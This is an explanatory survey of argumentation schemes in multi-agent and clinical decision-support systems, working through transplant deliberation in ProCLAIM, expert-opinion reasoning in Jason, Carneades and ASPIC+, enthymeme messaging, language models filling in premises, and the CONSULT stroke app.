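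Every argument has the form ⟨Context, Fact, Action, Effect, Negative goal⟩. The context is the set of facts that nobody disputes. The fact is what the speaker adds, the effect is what the speaker expects the action to lead to, and the negative goal is the harm that effect would amount to. An argument in favour of the action has "nil" as its negative goal.

### A disputed lung

One of the three dialogues that Tolchinsky and colleagues present in 2007 concerns a donor with *Streptococcus viridans* endocarditis, a bacterial infection of the lining of the heart. It has four moves:

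| Move | What it adds | Expected effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A lung is available and a patient needs one, so transplant it | None | None |
| B | The donor has endocarditis | The recipient catches the infection | Severe infection |
| C | Give the recipient penicillin as well | The infection does not develop | None |
| D | The recipient is allergic to penicillin | Anaphylaxis | "Severe infection" |

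Move B answers the critical question attached to A, which asks whether there is a contraindication, a medical reason against the treatment. B in turn opens three questions:

- Is there some further fact that would stop the effect from occurring?
- Is there a fact that would make the effect harmless?
- Could an additional action prevent it?

The doctor who proposes penicillin is answering the last of these. But a new treatment can also cause harm, so the mediator then invites objections to the treatment, such as D.

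The last cell of the table repeats a mistake from the paper. Anaphylaxis is an allergic reaction, not an infection. The objection is still a good one, and the error is easy to spot because the harm has its own field.

In a second dialogue about the same proposal, the donor smoked (S), but has no chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways usually shortened to COPD (N). Putting the two dialogues together gives a tree in which each argument attacks the one it is indented under:

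- A: transplant the lung
  - B: the donor has endocarditis
    - C: give penicillin
      - D: the recipient is allergic to penicillin
  - S: the donor smoked
    - N: the donor has no COPD

Before anyone mentions the allergy, nothing attacks C or N, so both enter the grounded extension. Between them they defeat B and S, the only attackers of A, so A also enters and the transplant is justified.

The allergy changes the result:

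1. F(∅) = {D, N}, the arguments that nothing attacks.
2. F({D, N}) = {B, D, N}, because D defeats C, which was the only attacker of B.
3. F({B, D, N}) = {B, D, N}, so the calculation stops.

A is now defeated because B attacks it and survives. The reply about smoking still succeeds but no longer helps, because the proposal has to survive every branch of the tree.

### When both answers are acceptable

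The same proposal can also remain undecided. The 2005 paper treats the smoking history and the absence of COPD as rival criteria that attack each other. In its example, the donor has smoked 40 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 40 years. Guidelines of the time suggested discarding lungs from donors with more than 20 to 30 pack-years, but some physicians thought any smoking history could be acceptable if the donor had no COPD and no scarring on the chest X-ray.

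If S and N attack each other with equal strength, neither is in the grounded extension. Without the allergy, that extension contains only C. C answers the endocarditis objection, but A is neither defeated nor justified, so the mediator would reject the transplant under the 2007 rule.

In 2005, Tolchinsky and colleagues used a more permissive test. The mediator accepts a unit's position if its arguments form an admissible set, meaning they don't attack one another and together defend each member against every attack. "The lung is viable" and "the donor has no COPD" form such a set, and so does "the donor smoked" alone. The mediator can therefore approve one hospital's decision to take the lung and another's decision to refuse it.

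This makes more sense for finding a hospital willing to use the organ than for settling a factual question, because one hospital with defensible reasons is enough. But a patient whose unit takes the lung bears the risk that the other doctors were right.

Units don't have complete freedom to choose between arguments. An attack fails if the mediator or the unit prefers the argument under attack, much as in Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, and the mediator's knowledge base limits which preferences it will accept. Four patients show the effect. The donor smoked, has no COPD and carries hepatitis C:

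| Patient | Can the unit justify accepting? | Can it justify refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Has hepatitis C | Yes | Yes, because of the smoking |
| Is close to death | Yes | Yes, because of the hepatitis |
| Has hepatitis C and is close to death | Yes | No |
| Has neither condition | No | Yes |

For the third patient, the donor's virus is not a valid objection, and under the rules in the knowledge base a unit cannot rank smoking above the needs of someone close to death. If the unit cites smoking anyway, the mediator adds the missing argument about the patient's condition and rejects the refusal. These rules reflect medical opinion of about 2005 and are not a guide to current practice. Many of the permissive rules come from a 2003 article by Antonio López-Navidad and Francisco Caballero, who are two of the 2005 paper's five authors, so the example does not show how widely other doctors accepted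 them.

The second patient's unit can accept this lung by ranking the patient's need above the hepatitis, then refuse the next one by reversing that ranking. Tolchinsky and colleagues notice this inconsistency and leave it for future work. An auditor could already find it because both decisions are on record.

Records of this kind can also reveal something about a unit's real reasons. A single exchange can't show whether a unit that cites smoking actually refused because it had no surgeon free. But the paper describes a unit that has repeatedly argued for organs and then declined them, citing logistics. The next time that unit wants an organ, the mediator adds a "logistical problem" argument against it, and the unit has to commit to having no such problem. This is a modest test of faithfulness that uses what the unit did after earlier arguments to judge how seriously to take the next one.

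### Why medicine needed its own schemes

PARMA's questions, such as "Does the action have bad side effects?", are relevant but too general to be much use to a program checking a lung. The program needs questions about which donor facts matter, what they could lead to in a recipient and which treatments might prevent it. A scheme written for transplants can include these. The abstract of *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* (Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons for such schemes: they keep the deliberation focused, let different kinds of agent take part, and make it possible to reuse earlier deliberations as evidence. Reuse depends on the format, because a program can recognise that two hospitals had the same argument if they recorded their objections under the same headings.

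Jackson and Schneider (2024), in *What Can Be Learned about Argument Schemes from Other Fields*, make the stronger claim that everyday schemes cannot adequately describe argument in specialised fields, because these fields invent their own methods of inference. For example, randomised clinical trials support warrants such as "penicillin prevents this infection". A critic of a trial has to ask questions that no everyday scheme mentions, such as how the researchers assigned the patients.

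Specialised schemes take a lot of work to build and are hard to reuse in other fields. Tolchinsky and colleagues admit that they constructed their first medical schemes in a "somewhat ad-hoc fashion", which made it difficult to apply ProCLAIM elsewhere. As a compromise, their 2007 schemes use the five-part form, which is general enough to describe a transplant or a chemical spill. The designers intended to build the detailed schemes for each field on top of it. Someone who knows the field still has to build those schemes and update them as the medicine changes.

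### How past cases revise a warrant

A guideline that rejects the lungs of heavy smokers is an explicit warrant, and its backing is the outcomes of earlier patients. ProCLAIM stores transplants with the arguments for and against them, so that new outcomes can change the backing. Its case-based reasoning engine looks for similar past cases. If it finds sufficient evidence that a criterion works badly, its conclusion overrides the knowledge base.

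In the smoking example, the mediator at first treats the two criteria as equally strong. Suppose hospitals then transplant several lungs from smokers without COPD, and the patients do well. The engine may then rate "no COPD" as the stronger argument, and the mediator may reject a refusal based on smoking alone. If the patients do badly, the engine may instead rate the smoking argument as stronger.

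The engine could also propose the COPD criterion if nobody had written it down. Surgeons already gave smokers' lungs to some patients who were close to death. If the lungs without COPD worked as well as non-smokers' lungs, the engine might detect the pattern and suggest the criterion as a new argument.

This only works if hospitals sometimes break the existing rules, because a discarded lung has no outcome that could show a rule is too strict. Tolchinsky and colleagues therefore let the mediator accept an argument that neither the guidelines nor past cases support if it comes from a unit with a good reputation, meaning one that has usually kept its commitments and transplanted organs successfully. If the transplants succeed, units with similar reputations can use the same argument, and later so can units with worse reputations. Once reputation no longer makes a difference, the argument goes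 into the knowledge base as a general criterion.

Extending the exception in stages is sensible, because a good result may come from an unusually skilled surgical team. But the paper doesn't specify how many successes are enough evidence or how to account for differences between patients. For example, lungs from smokers might look dangerous only because surgeons gave them to patients who were already dying.

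Reputation also gives hospitals an incentive to refuse the doubtful organs that the designers want them to accept. A hospital can keep a good record by accepting only easy cases, and it risks that record each time it tries a doubtful organ. It can limit the damage by giving valid reasons for a failure, though the paper does not say by how much.

The argument tree alone therefore doesn't fully explain a decision to an auditor. Two hospitals can submit identical arguments and get different answers because their reputations differ. An auditor can repeat the calculation only if the record also includes the strength of each argument, the past cases behind it and the reputation score at the time.

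### Objections that nobody can raise

The mediator offers only moves that the repository contains. Tolchinsky and colleagues describe the repository as covering every line of reasoning that participants should pursue on an issue, but it is hard to write such a complete list in advance. Their schemes from 2007 leave out at least two important objections.

One objection that these schemes don't allow is that a stated fact is false, although the first question on PARMA's list is whether the circumstances are true. When an agent objects that the donor has endocarditis, the infection becomes part of the context for the replies. Any new facts B must then be "consistently relevant" to the context A, which means that no member of B already follows from A and that A and B together contain no contradiction. This rule stops the parties from repeating themselves, but it also stops a doctor from replying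 that the laboratory mixed up the samples and the donor never had endocarditis.

An objector in ProCLAIM must name a harm that the transplant would cause, so it cannot object that the patient might do better to wait. If a stable patient could safely wait a month for a healthier lung, that is a good reason to refuse a doubtful one, even if it would probably work. PARMA does have questions about alternatives.

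The presumption in favour of the action makes such gaps more serious. A proposal that meets no objection succeeds, whether because it is safe or because the repository had no scheme for the objection, and the record looks the same in both cases. There is a reasonable argument for the presumption in transplantation, where discarding a usable lung can also kill someone. It would be harder to defend for an action that people can easily postpone.

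Other parts of the design reduce the risk. The mediator can add considerations that both parties overlooked, such as a journey long enough to damage the organ, and the case engine can supply arguments from similar deliberations. But these additions come from what the system already holds. Arguments from hospitals with good reputations can introduce new criteria, if those hospitals can express them. Another easy precaution would be to let participants enter an objection in their own words when no scheme fits and send it to a person, so that an auditor would at least know that somebody had tried to object.

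The designers also decide which rules are open to argument. The 2005 paper cites OCATT as treating hepatitis C in a donor as an absolute contraindication, but lets units argue for using the organ anyway. But CARREL discards any organ with a malignant tumour before it reaches the mediator.

### Wastewater, prototypes and the missing trial

Tolchinsky's doctoral thesis, *ProCLAIM* (2012), applies the model to transplants and to industrial wastewater. In the wastewater case, agents argue about whether a factory's discharge is environmentally safe. Aulinas, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2007) had already proposed this use because discharges are varied and unpredictable and the rivers receiving them are complex. This second application is evidence that the general form of argument is not specific to medicine.

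Wastewater is also a harder test of the repository. *Management of industrial wastewater discharges in river basins through agents' argumentation* (2009), a thesis from the University of Girona, points out that a growing number of pollutants are unknown and that their combined effects are very hard to predict. An agent can't object to a substance nobody has identified, so a presumption of safety is weakest here. The thesis's prototypes, which reason and deliberate about discharges, are written in answer set programming, where the programmer states rules and the computer finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them.

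Neither the 2005 nor the 2007 paper describes a clinical trial or any measured effect on how many donor organs are discarded, and the abstracts of the 2012 article and Tolchinsky's thesis report no such result. The researchers constructed the dialogues about lungs as illustrations. *Extending CARREL's Architecture for Agents to Argue*, a technical report by Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, says only that deliberation has the "potential" to increase the supply of organs.

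The proposal combines two changes that a trial would have to separate. CARREL would tell every suitable hospital about an organ the coordinator had rejected, and make the hospitals argue about it. The first change might save most of the organs without argumentation schemes, since a unit that wanted the organ could ask for it. To find out what the arguments add, researchers would need to compare ProCLAIM with a plain notice sent to the same hospitals, and track how patients fare as well as how many organs are saved.

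## Agents programmed with schemes: who must answer a critical question

In ProCLAIM, a mediator holds the schemes and rules on objections. Without a mediator, each agent needs its own schemes and must judge for itself whether an argument has survived its critical questions. Reed and Walton (2005), in *Towards a formal and implemented model of argumentation schemes in agent communication*, proposed giving agents schemes to use in their messages. They based their formal system on the schemes people use in ordinary language, and reported gains in flexibility, scope, knowledge sharing and computational efficiency. The efficiency gain is plausible because a scheme specifies which premises an agent should look for, which narrows the search.

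The hard case for such an agent is a critical question that nobody can answer. Suppose a program has a doctor's statement that smoking causes cancer but no information about whether the doctor is reliable. It must still decide how to treat the argument, and different systems use different defaults.

### Mary the doctor

*A computational model of argumentation schemes for multi-agent systems* (Panisson, McBurney and Bordini, 2021) sets out a framework for agents written in Jason, a belief-desire-intention programming language in which programmers write an agent's beliefs as logical facts and rules. Panisson and Trajano summarize the framework in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*. A scheme is a tuple ⟨sn, C, P, CQ⟩ of a name, a conclusion, a set of premises and a set of critical questions. The programmer stores the premises and conclusion as a defeasible rule and tags the rule with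 the scheme's name. The questions carry the same tag, so an agent that has used the rule can find them.

Their example is a scheme called "role to know", a close relative of argument from expert opinion:

`role(Agent, Role), role_to_know(Role, Domain), asserts(Agent, Conclusion), about(Conclusion, Domain) ⇒ Conclusion`

The capitalised words are variables. An agent builds an argument by matching the premises against facts it already has:

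1. Mary is a doctor, `role(mary, doctor)`. This fits the first premise, so Agent becomes mary and Role becomes doctor.
2. Doctors know about cancer, `role_to_know(doctor, cancer)`. Domain becomes cancer.
3. Mary asserts that smoking causes cancer, `asserts(mary, causes(smoking, cancer))`. Conclusion becomes `causes(smoking, cancer)`.
4. That statement is about cancer, `about(causes(smoking, cancer), cancer)`. This fits the last premise, with no variables left to fill.
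5. The agent draws the conclusion `causes(smoking, cancer)`.

The agent then makes the same replacements in the four critical questions:

| Critical question | In Mary's case | Can the agent answer yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the role involve knowing whether the conclusion is true? | `role_to_know(doctor, causes(smoking, cancer))` | Only with an extra rule |
| Is the source reliable? | `reliable(mary)` | No, it has no information |
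| Did the source assert the conclusion? | `asserts(mary, causes(smoking, cancer))` | Yes |
| Does the source have the role? | `role(mary, doctor)` | Yes |

An argument is acceptable to an agent only if the agent can derive every premise from what it knows and can derive a positive answer to every critical question.

The last two questions repeat premises, so their answers are yes whenever the premises hold. The first question nearly repeats a premise, but with the conclusion in place of the domain. To answer it, the agent needs a further rule that anyone who knows about a domain knows whether each statement in it is true. That is a strong rule, since a family doctor can know about cancer without knowing whether a particular food additive causes it. Panisson and Trajano's example doesn't include such a rule, but if the agent had one, only `reliable(mary)` would remain to be established.

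The agent rejects the argument because it can't derive that Mary is reliable. It would also reject the argument if it knew she was a liar. In *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues write `¬reliable(mary)` when Mary is unreliable and `not(reliable(mary))` when the agent doesn't know whether she is reliable. An auditor should want the log to distinguish these cases, because someone can dispute the first with evidence about Mary, while the second only reflects missing information that someone could supply.

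Panisson and Trajano say that their design keeps the critical questions implicit and so avoids writing them as additional premises. That is true of how the programmer writes the scheme, but the second condition has the same form as the first, so each question is in effect one more premise that the agent has to prove. The design does change the record, because an agent that sends Mary's argument to another agent sends the four premises without its grounds for thinking her reliable. An auditor needs a copy of the agent's beliefs from that moment to see those grounds.

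### When nobody knows whether Mary is reliable

Carneades, the software that Thomas Gordon built around Walton's theory, sorts critical questions by who has the burden of proof. The proponent must support an ordinary premise from the start. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the proponent must support it. An exception defeats the argument only if the challenger proves it. If a programmer treats Mary's reliability as an exception, as Atkinson and colleagues do with the trustworthiness of an expert witness, her argument stands because nobody has shown that she is unreliable.

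ASPIC+ is a framework for building arguments from rules. Henry Prakken, one of its designers, treats a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to possible attacks. Besides rebutting and undercutting, ASPIC+ has undermining, which argues that a premise is false. A set of preferences determines which attacks succeed, and Dung's method then determines which arguments are accepted. The reliability question points to an undercutter. Without evidence that Mary is unreliable, nobody can build that undercutter, so nothing attacks her argument and it enters the grounded extension.

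Atkinson and colleagues describe a dialogue system by Prakken, Reed and Walton that leaves an argument with a challenged premise out of its calculation until someone supports the premise. Asking "Is she a doctor?" has this effect because it challenges a premise, but merely asking "Is she reliable?" changes nothing.

The verdicts on Mary's argument depend on the system and, in Carneades, on how the programmer has filed the question:

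| What happens | Jason framework | Carneades, exception | Carneades, assumption | ASPIC+, undercutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about her reliability or asks | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Someone asks, but nobody has evidence | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Someone shows that she is unreliable | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Someone shows that she is reliable | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

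Carneades and ASPIC+ reach the same result when no agent knows whether an exception applies, but they leave different records. In Carneades, the argument includes the exception, so an auditor can see that reliability was a possible objection and that no agent raised it. The ASPIC+ framework may contain nothing about reliability, because no one built the undercutter. A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit assumption that no exception applies.

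*A functional perspective on argumentation schemes* recommends something similar for a neighbouring scheme. In its example, Ms Peters is in a position to know whether Mr Jones was at a party and says that he was. The paper adds two premises that people rarely state, the rule that serves as the warrant and a statement that the circumstances are not abnormal for applying it. With both in the record, a challenger can reject the rule, or accept it and argue that this case is abnormal.

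The two Carneades columns are more worrying because a programmer can reverse a verdict by moving reliability from one category to the other, without learning anything about Mary. Prakken, Reed and Walton's dialogue system partly remedies this by letting a party answer a challenge with an argument that the challenger has the burden of proof. This opens a side-dialogue about the burden, so the log contains reasons for the allocation. The categories are also a simplification, since Prakken and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor later distinguished seven kinds of proof burden.

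The Jason rule is cautious in Mary's case but less cautious when experts disagree. Suppose the agent knows that Mary is reliable, and a second doctor, Pietro, about whom it knows nothing, asserts that smoking does not cause cancer. The Jason agent discards Pietro's argument at the acceptance check, before it compares any arguments, and believes Mary. In ASPIC+, the agent compares both arguments, which attack each other. Unless the agent has a reason to prefer Mary's, neither argument is in the grounded extension, and the agent withholds belief.

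A strict entry test therefore screens out objections along with claims, which is a bad default for warnings. If an unfamiliar nurse reports that a patient is allergic to penicillin, an agent shouldn't ignore the report because it has no record of the nurse. Presuming that sources are reliable has the opposite weakness, since anyone can connect a program that lies to an open system. Sorting the critical questions one at a time, as in Carneades, can handle both problems if someone sorts them for the particular use and records the choice.

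The researchers behind the Jason framework have themselves used both defaults. Panisson, McBurney and Bordini, in *Towards an Enthymeme-Based Communication Framework in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a protocol for arguing about an expert's assertion:

1. One agent asserts a claim.
2. The other accepts it if it has no argument against it. Otherwise, it asks for a justification.
3. The first agent sends its argument.
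4. The second accepts the claim unless it still has an argument against it. It can then assert the opposite, or assert a negative answer to one of the critical questions.

An agent that knows nothing about Mary's reliability can't answer that question negatively, so under this protocol it accepts her argument. Perhaps the strict rule governs what an agent concludes for itself and the lenient rule governs what it accepts from others, in which case an agent can accept a conclusion from a colleague that it would have refused to draw from the same facts.

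The second step can also leave auditors with no argument to inspect. If an agent has no counterargument, it accepts the claim before hearing any reason for it, so the log contains only the assertion and the acceptance.

An auditor who moves between these systems also has to check how each one names attacks. The enthymeme paper uses "undercutting" for one agent's argument that Pietro has no degree and so is not a doctor. In ASPIC+ this would be undermining, because it attacks a premise.

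### Asking for a scheme, and leaving it out

An agent that receives Mary's argument can find the right critical questions only if it recognises the argument's scheme. Panisson and Trajano describe two types of message for cases where it doesn't. The agent sends `question_scheme` to ask which scheme the other agent used, and the other agent supplies it with `inform_scheme`. The first agent then has the general rule behind the argument and knows that Mary's reliability is one of the things to ask about.

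Agents in the same organisation can skip this exchange because they all have the same schemes. They can also leave out much of the argument. In the enthymeme framework, an agent takes the full support for its conclusion, S, and removes everything that belongs to the shared schemes or the shared records of the organisation:

S′ = S \ (Δ_Org ∪ Δ_AS)

The 2022 paper calls the doctor John. The full support consists of four premises and the rule. Every agent in the hospital already knows the rule, that John is a doctor, and that doctors know about cancer, so the message includes only what John asserted, the fact that it concerns cancer, the conclusion, the scheme's name and the values that replace its variables. The receiver fills in the rest. In a test of this kind of exchange, Panisson and colleagues found that messages became 45% to 51% shorter, which matters to agents on a slow mobile network.

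The receiver tags every premise with the sender's name and adds a second tag to those it restored itself, so an auditor can see which premises the sender left out. The sender is publicly committed to all the premises, including the restored ones, and can't disown them.

Panisson and colleagues prove that the receiver understands the short message as if it had received the full one. The proof assumes that the platform keeps the shared knowledge identical and up to date for every agent. Neither of the two scenarios they ran to check the method tested what happens when that assumption fails. If a programmer revises the scheme in one agent but not the other, the receiver will restore a premise the sender never used and record the sender as committed to it.

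Differences in vocabulary are easier to overlook. "Doctors know about cancer" is `knows(doctor, cancer)` in the 2022 paper and `role_to_know(doctor, cancer)` in the 2025 paper. A program that matches symbols treats these as unrelated, although a person sees at once that they mean the same thing. Two agents that followed different papers by the same researcher would therefore fail to match each other's premises. An `inform_scheme` message would transmit the rule but not the fact that the two terms are equivalent.

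Agents can also use the same word for different things. In another of the paper's examples, a nurse explains to two cancer patients, Alice and Bob, that smoking probably caused their illness. The rule she uses requires evidence that the patient has been doing the harmful thing for a long time. Bob has smoked for years, so he accepts the explanation. Alice objects that she doesn't smoke, but accepts it when the nurse replies that she has been breathing in her husband's smoke. The nurse's answer is reasonable, but the recorded premise is still `evidence(alice, smoking)`, so an auditor who reads it will think Alice smokes.

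The other scenario that Panisson and colleagues tested involves two hospitals that share schemes but not staff records. Bob, this time a heart patient, collapses while travelling abroad. Joe, a doctor at the local hospital, asks an agent at Bob's own hospital for his records:

1. The agent refuses. Its argument states that Joe is a receptionist at an external hospital and that no rule gives such people access to patient data.
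2. Joe replies that he is a doctor. The agent refuses again, because external doctors don't have access either.
3. Joe says that Bob is unconscious. This brings in an emergency rule, and the agent releases the records.

Joe could correct the first mistake because the message stated his category. The agent had to include the category because the hospitals had no common staff list. Messages were still 45% to 46% shorter, almost the same reduction as in the other scenario, which suggests that agents can state the facts a stranger might dispute without making messages much longer.

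The protocol has no step for the agent to ask Joe for proof that he is a doctor or that Bob is unconscious. When a patient may be dying, it is probably right not to put the burden of proof on the person requesting the records. But a thief who knew the rules could get Bob's records by making the same two claims.

### Seventy-three schemes and a murder trial

In 2024, Ferreira and colleagues published a knowledge base of 73 argumentation schemes that agents can share. Programmers can import the schemes individually or by subject. Twenty-two are general schemes from Walton, Reed and Macagno's compendium, 11 concern legal cases, and 40 concern allocating hospital beds.

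The 40 schemes come from an earlier project, a conversational agent that helps hospital staff allocate beds. This one administrative task needed almost twice as many schemes as the general part of the collection contains. Ferreira and colleagues cite the bed agent as a working application but don't report whether it improved bed allocation or whether staff found its arguments helpful.

Each scheme comes with a sentence template, which the agent fills in from the argument it has built. For Mary, the agent explains that she is a doctor, that doctors know about cancer, that she asserts smoking causes cancer, and that we should therefore believe it. This helps make the explanation faithful, because the agent produces it from the same argument it used to reach its conclusion.

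A template can still leave out the important part. Ferreira and colleagues demonstrate the system with a fictional trial in which John is accused of murdering Joana to keep her quiet after she saw him steal a chicken. Scarlett testifies that John killed Joana, but Laura testifies that she was with John at the time. Because the two statements conflict, the agent reaches no conclusion until it learns that Laura is married to John. It then treats her as biased, sets her testimony aside, and concludes that John murdered Joana intentionally.

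The printed explanation states that Laura has no credibility in this matter but omits the only reason for this, the marriage, which the diagram of the argument does include. A judge who read only the text would have nothing to challenge, even though a defence lawyer would want to dispute the rule that spouses make biased witnesses.

The other fault concerns John's intention. The scheme's first premise is that a person with a motive is more likely to have acted intentionally, but its conclusion is that John did act intentionally. In Toulmin's terms, the claim lacks the warrant's qualifier, "more likely". The template prints the conclusion and omits the premise that contains the qualifier.

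The demonstration also doesn't specify a standard of proof. Once Laura's testimony is set aside, one uncontradicted witness is enough to establish that John killed Joana. Carneades lets its users set a standard for each disputed point, and a criminal court would want a high one here.

### When a language model supplies the premise

Templates turn formal arguments into sentences, but people don't follow templates when they talk to agents. To interpret what people say, the Brazilian researchers first tried Rasa, a chatbot program. It learned to recognise the scheme behind a sentence with good accuracy, even when parts of the argument were missing, but it had trouble identifying the individual premises.

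They have since turned to large language models. Panisson and Trajano describe a system that first identifies the scheme, then gives the model examples of it in both English and formal notation. The model writes the new argument in the formal notation. If the speaker has left something out, the model infers it from the structure of the scheme and its own general knowledge. A related system searches blog posts and other documents for arguments and converts those too.

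Panisson and Trajano describe the test results without giving scores. The models translated simple arguments well and did better on complex ones when they had more examples. They identified the schemes of incomplete arguments with good accuracy and reconstructed the arguments effectively, even with half of the premises or conclusion missing. These results are encouraging, but the summary doesn't include how often the models supplied a wrong premise or how the researchers decided that a premise was wrong. Researchers who delete a premise from a complete argument can check whether a model restores it, but with a real speaker there may be no complete argument to check against.

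In Panisson and Trajano's example, someone says that Mary asserts smoking causes cancer, and that we should therefore believe it. The model returns the complete "role to know" argument, including the premises that doctors know about cancer and that Mary is a doctor. Panisson and Trajano attribute this to the model's general knowledge and its matching of variables across the scheme. That could explain the premise about doctors but not the one about Mary, because general knowledge doesn't include the profession of an unidentified woman called Mary. The scheme had an empty slot for a role, and the model filled it with a likely one.

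An agent can't reliably detect an invented premise by asking the critical questions. One of these questions is whether Mary is a doctor. But when an agent in the 2022 framework evaluates an argument it has received, it temporarily adds the argument's premises to its own knowledge. If it treats the model's output the same way, it will use the invented premise to answer that question. Only the question of Mary's reliability still requires independent information, and an agent that presumes she is reliable won't look for any.

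Panisson and Trajano describe language models as interfaces to the symbolic reasoning rather than as reasoners. That is fair when a model only translates, but a model that supplies the premise "Mary is a doctor" does part of the reasoning, because the conclusion depends on that premise. They do list the grounding of model outputs among the problems still to solve.

The premise should therefore count as the model's until the speaker confirms it. In the older framework, the sender could be held responsible for unstated premises because both agents had the same schemes and staff records, and the sender had deliberately left out what the receiver already had. A person chatting with an agent has not agreed to this and may never have heard of the scheme. The second tag from the enthymeme framework would help, but the complete argument in Panisson and Trajano's example carries only the scheme's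 name. A further tag could identify the model as the source of a premise, and the agent could treat that premise as an assumption that someone has already questioned.

The agent could then ask the speaker whether Mary is a doctor. The speaker might answer that Mary is a teacher who read the claim in a warning on a cigarette packet. In that case the argument depends on the reliability of whoever wrote the warning, and the agent has been checking the wrong source.

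## Giving reasons to patients and clinicians: the CONSULT system

CONSULT, a mobile app for people recovering from a stroke, gives its reasons to patients and their doctors, whereas the Jason agents mostly give theirs to other programs. Researchers at King's College London and other British universities have worked on it since 2017. The app combines readings from a blood pressure cuff, a smartwatch and a heart-monitoring patch with the patient's health record, clinical guidelines, and the preferences of patient and doctor. Its main purpose is to help keep blood pressure down, which lowers the risk of a second stroke.

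### Proposing a treatment

CONSULT's central scheme, the argument scheme for a proposed treatment, dates from 2018, when Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, in *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*, set out the first version of the system. It resembles PARMA's scheme for actions without the values:

- Premise: the facts about the patient are F.
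- Premise: the goal is G.
- Premise: treatment T promotes G.
- Conclusion: T should be considered.

In *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support*, Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021) gave the scheme four critical questions. Each question leads to another scheme, which the program uses to build the objection.

| Critical question | Scheme for the objection | Ways to challenge the objection |
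|---|---|---|
| Has T failed for this patient before? | Patient medical history | The earlier treatment differed from T |
| Has T caused side effects? | Negative side effect | Someone can relieve the side effect, or something else caused it |
| Do the patient's facts rule T out? | Contraindication | None |
| Would another treatment achieve G? | Proposed treatment | The same four questions |

The contraindication scheme has no critical questions because the general scheme behind it, argument from danger, has none. That is a poor reason to leave them out of a medical version, because a contraindication can depend on the patient. In the transplant cases, hepatitis C in a donor was a contraindication for most patients but not for a patient who already had the virus.

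The treatments come from the high blood pressure guideline issued by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. As a first treatment, the guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug called an ARB for people under 55. People over 55, and black people of African or Caribbean family origin at any age, get a calcium-channel blocker (CCB), or a thiazide-like diuretic if a CCB doesn't suit them. Programmers turn each recommendation into a rule, such as `action(ccb) :- age(Patient, A), A > 55, step(1)`, where `:-` means "if".

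Explicit rules like this are easy to check. For example, the rules that Sassoon and colleagues print cover people under 55 and people over 55, but not people who are exactly 55. The guideline's wording has the same gap. The 2018 rules closed it by putting 55-year-olds in the older group.

One of the 2021 case studies concerns Rachel, who is 60 and has had a stroke. At her first visit, the only argument is for a calcium channel blocker (CCB), so her GP prescribes it. A few days later she comes back with a headache, and the program builds two new arguments. One is that the CCB caused the headache and she should stop taking it. The other is for a thiazide-like diuretic. If the GP agrees that the CCB caused the headache, the diuretic is the only remaining treatment option.

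If the GP thinks something else caused the headache, that judgement defeats the side-effect argument and reinstates the argument for the CCB. But the argument for the diuretic also stays in the framework, so the system presents the two drugs as equally acceptable. The guideline offers the diuretic only to people whom a CCB doesn't suit, and the GP has rejected the only evidence that a CCB doesn't suit Rachel. Anyone who compares the framework with the guideline can see that it needs one more attack, from the GP's judgement to the argument for the diuretic.

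### Eric and his doctor disagree

Eric, the patient in the 2018 paper, is 52 and overweight and has just had a stroke. He would rather change his diet and exercise more than take a drug, but his GP wants to prescribe one. The program starts with five options: a change of lifestyle, or a low or high dose of either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. The 2018 scheme had a critical question about cheaper equivalents, which eliminates both doses of the ARB. Three arguments are left:

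- L: change lifestyle.
- D: take a low dose of the ACE inhibitor.
- H: take a high dose of it.

D and H attack each other because Eric can't take both doses. L attacks D and H because Eric sees a lifestyle change as a replacement for drugs. Neither drug argument attacks L, since someone who takes a drug can still exercise.

CONSULT treats a preference as an argument that attacks an attack. For example, the GP's preference for H over L disables L's attack on H. Other arguments can attack this preference, whereas in Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks the ranking that makes an attack fail is outside the framework. Eric's preference for L and the GP's preference for drugs attack each other, and breaking the tie requires an argument about whose preferences take precedence.

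| | Eric's take precedence | The GP's take precedence |
|---|---|---|
| L's attacks on D and H | Succeed | Fail |
| D against H | L has defeated both | H wins, because the GP prefers the higher dose |
| Recommendation | Change lifestyle | Take the high dose and change lifestyle |

The system can therefore trace its recommendation of the drug to the precedence of the GP's preferences over Eric's. Someone must decide that precedence in advance, and the system contains no reason for it. A doctor defending the drug would probably cite Eric's blood pressure, but Kökciyan and colleagues list only his age, ethnicity and weight. An auditor can find the premise that determines the recommendation and see that nothing supports it.

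### From an argument to a sentence

CONSULT produces its explanations from templates, much as the Jason agents do. In *An argumentation-based approach to generate domain-specific explanations* (Kökciyan, Parsons and colleagues, 2021), the template for the treatment scheme has blanks for the treatment, the guideline step and the goal. CONSULT also has templates for attacks, so it can explain why one argument counts against another.

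The example patient is Baula, a 32-year-old stroke survivor of African origin. A CCB has brought her blood pressure down to 130/90, but her ankles have swollen. The program counters the objection about swelling with the argument that the drug works. This leaves the arguments for the CCB and the diuretic attacking each other as alternatives. The grounded extension would contain neither, so the program instead computes preferred extensions, the largest of the admissible sets that ProCLAIM also used. There are two, one for each drug, and Baula's GP has to choose between them.

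The explanation for the diuretic is that it promotes the goal of reducing blood pressure. The CCB does too, so the explanation gives Baula no reason to switch. The sentence about her side effect is worse: "The scheme sef is a critical question of the scheme se." She needs to know that swollen ankles count against the CCB and that the program set them aside because the drug was working.

She might then object that a drug can work and still be intolerable. Sassoon and colleagues also assume this, and in their side-effect scheme, effectiveness doesn't count as a reply. The NICE guideline names oedema, a swelling caused by fluid, as a reason to use a diuretic instead. The 2018 rules withdraw the CCB from anyone with swollen ankles, so they would have given Baula a definite answer. The later schemes leave the choice open, and the printed sentences don't mention the rule that made the difference.

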